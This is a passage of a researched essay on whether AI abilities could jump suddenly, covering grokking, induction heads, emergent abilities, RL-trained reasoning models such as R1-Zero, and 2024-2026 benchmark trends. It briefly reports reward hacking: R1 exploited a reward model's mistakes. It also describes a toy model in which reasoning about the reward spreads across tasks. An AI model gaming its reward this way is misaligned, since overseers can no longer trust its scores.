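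Anybody who stopped the run after 50,000 updates would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The delay before it generalised depended heavily on the amount of data. In a similar table, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on unseen entries lagged less behind accuracy on seen ones.

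Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads off the sum. This suits modular addition because going past a full turn leads back to the start. They could then measure separately how well the rotation method and the memorised answers worked at each stage of training.

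| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Change inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method develops gradually alongside the memorised answers | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The sudden improvement followed 8,000 epochs of gradual change. The training procedure keeps shrinking the parameters, which favours the rotation method because it works with smaller ones. But the measures gave no advance warning, because Nanda and colleagues had derived them from the finished network. They also said they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

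Grokking depends a good deal on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, notes that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks. Nobody has shown that the measurements apply to large-scale training on text, which uses far more data and repeats it far less.

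### Induction heads

Ordinary language models do go through another sudden change during training, when they form induction heads. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After induction heads form, a model reading the opening of a Harry Potter novel gets better at completing "Dursleys", which has occurred before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has so far always preceded "Dursley".

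For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a passage to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and by 5 billion it was about 0.4. This means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The difference then hardly changed for the rest of training and was about the same for models of different sizes.

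Induction heads formed in the same short window, which for large models is perhaps 1% to 2% of the training run. The change was big enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve, the only bump the researchers found. A gain in arithmetic would be far too small to see in that curve.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token, so one-layer models never developed induction heads or much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. Removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. It is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time,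 sometimes judged from only 15 snapshots of a run, and the change that produced induction heads might have enabled other mechanisms too.

As with grokking, a model's parts may change less abruptly than the model as a whole. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) traced a sudden drop in a small transformer's loss to the formation of induction heads. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of those heads developed gradually, but their combined effect was sudden.

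Yudkowsky argued that a small addition to a design might bring ability across a huge range of tasks. The small change that let one-layer models learn from context is a modest example, since it improved predictions on many kinds of text. It was also easy to find in tiny models that need little compute.

### Abilities that appear in larger models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared finished models of different sizes, so their evidence is about how abilities change with scale rather than during training. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance typically stays close to guessing until compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above that level. They listed about two dozen examples, including these four.

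| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the steps | 9 × 10^19 | A 40-million-parameter LaMDA |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2 × 10^22 | A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | 3 × 10^23 | The largest GPT-3 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10^24 | The largest PaLM |

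The largest GPT-3 model failed the word-meaning test, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM passed with a similar design and more compute. A method's failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that it will always fail. But the abilities in the table appeared at amounts of compute spanning a factor of 28,000, so they are poor evidence that all abilities would appear at once.

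*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way researchers score answers creates most of these jumps. If a task has 10 steps and the model independently gets each one right with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 10 are right |
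|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

When a task takes many steps, raising accuracy on each step by less than a quarter can turn correct final answers from rare to usual. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits rather than wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities involved one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

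The objection makes the jumps less mysterious, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure of usefulness. For example, one wrong step invalidates a proof. If errors are independent, a system with 98% accuracy on each step has only a 13% chance of completing a 100-step task without a mistake, while one with 99.8% accuracy has an 82% chance. If general AI requires long projects, a steady fall in the error rate could therefore make it useful quite suddenly. Developers who tracked the error rate would see this coming, though the calculation is only a rough guide, because errors are not really independent and a system that corrects its mistakes will do better.

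### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

The way a test is scored doesn't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues retested two sets of exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. That probability can rise gradually even while the model still chooses the wrong option, but it stayed at the level of guessing until the model's overall loss fell below about 2.2, when it began to improve.

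Some tasks also require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, and changing how answers are scored would not remove that limit.

Chance is another source of apparent jumps. A random seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs of the same method can end differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters: runs that had learned a method that works on longer numbers, and runs that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

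The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. If it goes from 40% to 60%, the typical result changes from failure to success, so a researcher who trains one model of each size may see a jump. Zhao and colleagues found the same clusters in language models. They reset the top layer of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and continued its training on news mixed with exam questions. Some copies scored near zero, and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Much of the difference came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

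In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar randomness in when an ability appears within a run. They examined language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence of numbers appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs. It appeared earlier on average in larger models and never appeared in some small ones. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the change into the version saved just before it gave that version most of the ability. But they tested single prompts, and an average over many prompts would probably change less sharply.

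Large laboratories seldom repeat their biggest training runs, so an ability that appears in one of them could be due to luck. Luck matters much less for a broad collection of abilities. If a model had an independent 50% chance of gaining each of 500 abilities, about 95% of runs would produce between 228 and 272 of them. Only a shared cause could make most of them appear in one run and hardly any in another.

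### A smooth curve made of small jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how sudden gains and a smooth loss can coexist. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some are useful all the time and others hardly ever. If the *k*th most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), and the model learns the most useful skills first, then after it has learned *n* skills

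loss − minimum loss ∝ n^(−α).

With α = 0.4, the first skill is useful about 630 times as often as the hundredth, and doubling the number of skills removes 24% of the remaining loss. Each new skill lowers the loss in a small jump, but a model learns so many skills that the overall decline looks smooth.

To test the idea, the researchers built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, and the total loss followed a smooth curve.

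The theory fits real text less well. In language models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on a few tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most tokens depend on several skills, but the same pattern would appear if skills improved gradually, so the result can't confirm the theory. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give the theory more direct support. They grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways during training and found sudden gains in particular skills that didn't show in the overall loss curve.

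If this theory is right, a training run can contain thousands of sudden gains and still improve steadily overall. A sudden general gain would require a skill that many others depend on. The theory assumes that skills are separate, so it can't be used to rule out such a skill.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

Induction heads have become the standard case for forecasting. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before they form is roughly

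574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of passages in each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 passages per update and 407 million for 512. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

Results from simplified tasks may not carry over to real text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in one such task, the training time before induction heads appear grows with the square of the passage length. But in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, induction heads appeared after fewer training updates when passages were longer.

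The formula gives the same answer for every seed, but Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the differences between seeds. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings, and the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared after anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 updates. The attention head that records the previous token forms first, and the order in which the runs formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability. It gave a median warning of 975 updates, compared with 50 for an alarm based on the loss. Howe then fixed the prediction rule and tested it on new settings, where it predicted the right interval in 19 of 20 runs. In a language where the head was useful for another reason, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not develop the ability, but adding a second signal fixed this.

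This approach needs a known precursor, and nobody knows what the precursor of general ability would be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from looking back at finished runs. It also describes a method that doesn't need a precursor. Researchers give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and extrapolate from how much extra training it takes. This has predicted whether an ability would be present in models trained with up to four times as much compute, or about one year's growth in the largest runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another method, which measures a small model's success rate finely enough to detect progress that an ordinary test would score as zero.

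### Whether unrelated abilities have ever switched on together

A sudden jump to general AI during a training run would require many unrelated abilities to appear at about the same time. None of these experiments shows that, though a few come closer than the rest.

Du and colleagues tested their models on 12 sets of tasks. Performance on four of them began to improve at nearly the same point, when the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually as the loss fell further. These four sets covered only two kinds of task, exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. Performance on the other eight, which included reading comprehension and common sense, had been improving from the start.

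*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that BERT, an early language model from Google, suddenly got better at using word sequences of every length at the same time. But the researchers had saved few versions of the model from that part of the run, so gains that happened separately may have looked simultaneous. When they prevented one attention structure from forming, the gains came one after another. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed together, but they were statistics such as word length and vocabulary rather than different abilities.

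Induction heads have the broadest effect of any of these changes, because copying earlier patterns helps with almost any text. But they are only one mechanism, and they form when nearly all of a model's training is still ahead. They also give a new model no lead over its predecessor, which formed them early in its own training too. A sudden change during training could cause a jump in the historical record of AI abilities only if the best earlier model had stopped just short of that change.

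The lack of an example is moderate evidence against a sudden general transition in language models. A change that greatly improved predictions on most kinds of text should produce a visible bump in the loss, and Olsson and colleagues found only one. But the ability to carry out a long research project might improve predictions of so few tokens that it could appear without a bump. Most of the experiments also followed a few simple skills in models far too small to carry out such a project. Like the board game experiments, they are weak evidence about a new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects.

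## Reinforcement learning in reasoning models: a smaller change of method, measured

Most new language models go through a stage of training that is more like AlphaGo Zero's than like predicting text. After learning from human writing, the model is trained on problems, and a program rewards it for correct answers. The result is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. This was a smaller change of method than the change from MuZero to language models, but it is easier to measure because developers can give the same network the same tests before and after this stage.

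### Learning from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method to train a model called R1-Zero. For each update, the model received 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program then marked the solutions. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but not for the reasoning itself.

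Training compares each solution with the other attempts at the same question. A solution with reward r has an advantage of

(r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Other terms in the formula stop a single update from changing the model too much and keep it close to a recent copy of itself. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of solutions.

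So the model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 15% of the groups of 16 contain a right answer, but at once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 6,000 does. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. A network that writes random tokens will practically never solve a competition problem, so reasoning models are first trained on text.

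### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but disclosed little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which started from a 671-billion-parameter model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6% of the problems on an average attempt. After 10,400 updates it solved 77.9%, well above the average human competitor, and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The first version of the paper had given 71.0% for a single attempt. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes that score as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024. So the model improved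 very steeply during training but ended about level with an existing system, and OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek on this test lasted about four months.

R1-Zero's solutions grew longer throughout training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Its score and the length of its solutions also jumped together after update 8,200, because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of a solution.

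| | AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random play | A model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| Practice | 4.9 million games | 5.3 million solutions |
| Where the problems came from | Its own games | Roughly 200,000 questions with checkable answers |
| Updates | 700,000 | 10,400 |
| Result | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | About level with o1 on AIME |

R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero had similar amounts of practice, but AlphaGo Zero gained far more. If we treat each AIME problem as an opponent and apply the Elo formula, R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is a gain of about 510 points. AlphaGo Zero gained about 1,600 points between hours 15 and 40 alone. The comparison is rough, because averaging over easy and hard problems understates the gain on each, but R1-Zero clearly started with much more skill.

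The model may also have had some of the habits it seemed to discover before reinforcement learning began. The text it had learned from contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure allowed the starting model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

R1-Zero was much weaker on tasks where a program couldn't check the answer. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages that alternated between imitating good examples and reinforcement learning.

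| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Writing that a judge prefers to a rival's | 24.7% | 87.6% |

For the last kind of task, DeepSeek trained another network to predict which answers people would prefer and used its predictions as rewards. It did this only for the final 400 updates, because the model learned to exploit the network's mistakes when this training went on longer. In software engineering, checking each solution took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model. Neither limit applies to Go, which has a definite result and allows fast practice.

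### What the change was worth

The reinforcement learning in R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of the compute used for its text training, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. If DeepSeek had spent that compute on more text training instead, it would have removed only about 0.2% of the loss that better training could still remove. This estimate uses a common rule that ten times the compute removes about 11% of that loss.

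The compute multiplier was very large for competition mathematics but much smaller for software engineering as DeepSeek trained it. Because a method can be worth many years of progress on one test and a few months on another, a single figure for the whole change depends on how much weight each kind of work gets. That makes the change hard to compare with Greenblatt's threshold, which is two years of overall AI progress.

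Because reinforcement learning initially used so little compute, it also had room to grow fast. Khatri and colleagues note that the compute for it rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor between two versions of xAI's Grok. A developer that starts at R1-Zero's level, 3.75% of the compute used for text training, can increase it about 27-fold before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute, unless the developer cuts back on text training. So part of the progress in the first years of reasoning models came from catching up on a neglected kind of training, much as DeepMind caught up on neglected improvements in Go, and that part can't continue at the same pace.

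### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how returns change as such training grows. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) calls the result the first definitive paper on the subject. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

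R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of comparisons, the paper's best recipe had a B of about 2.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain, with B = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
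| 0.33 | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes only about nine times as much compute. Another tenfold increase after that adds very little, though a developer who saw only the earlier part of the curve might expect the rise to continue. The rise was also predictable. In the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. The fits generally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, though, so they can't rule out abrupt changes very early in training.

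Different methods had different ceilings. In one comparison, doing the network's final calculations with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same method differed by only about 0.02. Other popular adjustments, such as how to average the loss over solutions, mostly affected how fast a run reached its ceiling. When the researchers combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. As with the transformer's parts, the value of a change depends on the rest of the method.

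Allowing longer solutions and processing more problems in each update both slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. A laboratory that compared methods only in short runs would therefore sometimes discard the better one. Khatri and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating each method's ceiling from its early training curve, which worked for the stable methods they tested.

The ceiling applies to one model and one collection of problems. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. A plateau within one run is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models as a whole are near a limit, just as AlphaGo Zero's plateau was weak evidence about the limits of self-play.

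In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued, more pessimistically, that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently, and that much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from letting them write at greater length. Unlike training, which is paid for once, the extra writing adds to the cost of every question. If he is right, a single training run is less likely to produce a general AI that is cheap to use straight away.

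One reply is that long answers can become training data. A model uses a lot of compute on a hard problem, a checker confirms the solution, and the next model learns to reach it more directly. Another is that public comparisons can't separate the causes, because a new reasoning model often also has a new starting model and is tested under different settings. Both replies are reasonable, but the first describes improvement over several generations of models, which is gradual even when each generation improves a lot.

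### Whether the abilities are new

AlphaGo Zero discovered how to play Go through self-play. It's less clear whether reinforcement learning gives a reasoning model new abilities or only brings out those it already got from text. If it only brings out existing abilities, its gains are limited to what the text supplied. If it can build new ones, it might eventually take a model far past people, as self-play did in Go.

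In his 2026 post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that most of a reasoning model's ability comes from text. He accepts that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice, but compares it to an elephant next to Mount Everest. His first reason is that each token of text teaches the model something, while in reinforcement learning a solution thousands of tokens long is judged only once. He suggests that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of a model's training compute.

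Several readers objected to this measure. One pointed out that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up information but hardly matters, whereas a better way of reasoning might take up very little and matter enormously. Another asked why companies would devote a fifth or more of their compute to something so inefficient. Byrnes conceded that his wording was misleading and changed a heading to refer to information instead of capabilities. The first objection is a good one, because the amount of information in something doesn't determine its value.

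Better evidence comes from giving the original model more attempts. As Byrnes recounts, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model could solve a problem after reinforcement learning, the same model without it could usually solve that problem too, given up to about 1,000 tries. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

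If a model solves a problem on 0.5% of its attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning made rare successes common. That is still very useful, because someone with 1,000 different answers has to work out which one is right.

Lucky guesses complicate the test because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. A fair comparison has to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Wen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

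Studies of what changes inside the models mostly support Byrnes.

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that the internal changes are small and gradual, and concentrated in features to do with formatting. Adjusting these features directly, without any reinforcement learning, recovered about 80% of the gain.
- *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* examined 13 models and 10 training algorithms. A single dominant pattern of change in the parameters accounted for over 99% of the improvement, and it grew along a straight line, so early versions of a model predicted later ones.
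- Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that models learned from text.

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) looks for the cause in the starting model. It took versions of one 7-billion-parameter model from different points in its text training and trained two of them on identical solutions with identical random rewards, and the two responded differently. Since random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, a rise in a test score during reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the model has learned from its successes.

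In ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia study, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates, far more than was usual in such studies. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve however many times it tried. *ProRL is a pretty hard counter*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, describes this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning does more than bring out existing abilities. Byrnes is open to the claim but doubts that the study proves it. The study's graphs stop at 256 attempts, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 97% of the time.

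Byrnes also explains how a model could go from never solving a problem to often solving it without learning anything very new. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10^20 attempts, which is too rare for anyone to ever see. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. He wouldn't call that a new ability, since the model could already take every step.

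What we call it, however, hardly matters to the question of sudden jumps, because a model that looks incapable of a long project may only need to become more reliable at steps it can already take. Something like this happened with AI agents. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recounts that in 2023, programs that repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to carry out a plan soon got stuck, because the model made a small mistake early on and failed to correct it. In early 2024, StackBlitz tried to build a tool that writes whole applications, but found the models' code too inaccurate. The same idea worked with the models of mid-2024.

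### AlphaZero as the standard of comparison

Byrnes compares language models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in a few days of training. He sees nothing comparable from reinforcement learning in reasoning models. They take in existing human knowledge from text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it a little. He says mathematicians can usually follow a result found by a language model using ideas they already have, whereas a teenager seeing advanced number theory for the first time would need years of study to understand it.

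Byrnes supports this by noting that people can still read most of the models' written reasoning. Correct answers earn the reward whether or not a person can follow the reasoning, so he would expect the text to have become unreadable if reinforcement learning had transformed these models. One critic answered that a mathematician's notes can be readable even when the thinking behind them involves new concepts that are hard to put into words. Byrnes agreed that readable text could coexist with some new ways of thinking, but not with a total transformation.

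Another commenter objected that Go has properties few other fields share, so nobody should use it to predict how fast AI will improve elsewhere. Byrnes replied that this helps his case, because if reinforcement learning couldn't have built a vast body of new knowledge in a language model, then the knowledge in these models came from people. He seems right about the source of the knowledge, but his claim covers only models up to the middle of 2026, and he expects companies to use more and more reinforcement learning. He also warns that the experiments he cites used older, openly available models and less advanced methods than those of the leading laboratories.

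The distinction between imitation and discovery is also becoming harder to draw. According to one commenter, laboratories may have a person give hints until the model solves a problem, then remove the hints and train on the solution as if the model had found it alone. Another described models that learn by imitating the successful solutions of models trained with reinforcement learning, and so acquire by imitation abilities that the earlier models discovered.

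### Long waits and sudden gains

The way reinforcement learning works can produce a sudden gain on a particular problem. Suppose only one approach to the problem works, the model tries it with a small probability p, and practice on other problems doesn't help. Each update then raises p, on average, by an amount roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model tries the approach with probability p, and the other because an update changes a small probability roughly in proportion to its size. The smaller p is, the longer it takes to rise tenfold.

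| Chance of success rises from | Share of the training time |
|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 9% |
| 1% to 90% | About 1% |

Anyone testing the model with a few attempts would see only failure for nearly the whole run, then abrupt success, while a test with 100,000 attempts would show steady progress from early on. The abrupt success also takes about ten times as long to arrive for a model that starts at 0.001% as for one that starts at 0.01%. This may be one reason researchers who stop after a few hundred updates see little sign of new abilities.

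In practice, models apply some of what they learn from easier problems to harder ones, so the waits are shorter and the steps less regular. Training also uses thousands of problems that the model starts with different probabilities of solving, so the sudden gains come at different times. Average performance across the problems can then follow a smooth curve like the one Khatri and colleagues found, as it does when a model learns many separate skills from text.

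Networks of different sizes also perform very differently in reinforcement learning that starts without human examples. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* describes experiments by researchers at Princeton and the Warsaw University of Technology in which simulated bodies had to reach a goal. A network with 4 layers threw the body towards the goal, one with 16 layers learned to walk upright, and one with 256 learned to vault over walls. Performance rose sharply once the network had enough layers, and on the hardest task the deepest networks did over 1,000 times better than the standard one. Most programs of this kind had used between two and five layers, so anyone who could keep deeper networks stable during training could have had the same gain. The researchers needed three known techniques to do that, and the gain disappeared if any one of them was missing.

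This is a better analogy for Byrnes's prediction than reasoning models are, because the method does not imitate anyone and a partial version shows little about what the complete one can do. But the task is for one body to learn to move in a simulation, where practice is easy to get. Each result also comes from a separate network, and the researchers could have trained these networks in order of size.

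For general AI, the important case would be a habit of thought that helps with nearly every problem. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study one such habit, reasoning about how to earn a reward. Training reinforces a narrow trick only in the kind of task where it works, but can reinforce reasoning about the reward in every kind. In the toy model, even a very rare habit of reasoning about the reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, and a definite boundary separates the conditions in which this happens from those in which it doesn't. A developer who gradually added new kinds of task could cross that boundary unexpectedly, and the AI model's behaviour might then change in many tasks at once.

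The same argument might apply to useful habits, such as checking one's work or breaking a problem into parts. R1-Zero learned both while training on mathematics, programming and logic, but DeepSeek still had to train R1 in further stages before it could follow instructions or edit code well.

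## The record of frontier models, 2024 to 2026

R1-Zero improved greatly during training but ended up performing only about as well as a model OpenAI had released four months earlier. To count as a jump, a finished system would have to be about two years ahead of every earlier one. Companies have released models every few weeks since 2024, and independent groups have tested them on common scales, so we can check whether any model had such a lead.

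### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI fits one straight line through the reasoning models that held the record when they came out, and another through the record-holders of the older kind. A model's distance above a line converts into time:

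months ahead = 12 × (model's score − line's value on that date) / (line's rise per year).

OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. The trend line for reasoning models stood at 141.0 that day and rises by 14 points a year, so o1 was about six weeks ahead of it. The trend line for older models stood at 134.3 and rises by 6.4 points a year, which puts o1 almost 16 months ahead. The older models' line is the right one for judging the arrival of reasoning models, because a jump is measured against the rate of progress before it. But a jump also has to be a gain over the best earlier system.

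| Model | Compared with | Gain in points | Gain in months at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier model | 6.6 | 12 |
| o1, December 2024 | o1-mini, the best earlier model | 6.0 | 11 |
| o1, December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model of the older kind | 7.5 | 14 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o, OpenAI's own best model of the older kind | 13.3 | 25 |

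The arrival of reasoning models was about half a jump. Only the last row reaches two years, which would be a whole jump, and it leaves out OpenAI's rivals and the smaller o1-mini. Given Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini's score, the first row could be anywhere from 6 to 15 months.

GPT-4, an older release, comes closer to a sudden jump. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and a version of GPT-3.5 from that June scored 113.0. At the rate of progress that followed, a gain of 13.2 points takes about 25 months. But the index data start in 2023, so GPT-4's gain can't be compared with the rate before it, and a second version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the first. Much of GPT-4's lead also came from a larger training run, and Greenblatt's estimate of the gain in effective compute is far below his threshold for a huge jump.

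### One step, then a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the trend changed when reasoning models arrived. It used four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and a programming test called WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On the first three measures, a pair of separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

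The two lines on the index are 4.7 points apart at the release of o1-mini, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate. Around that time, however, developers both used more reinforcement learning and let models spend more computation on each answer, so the nine months can't all be credited to a better way of training. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check.

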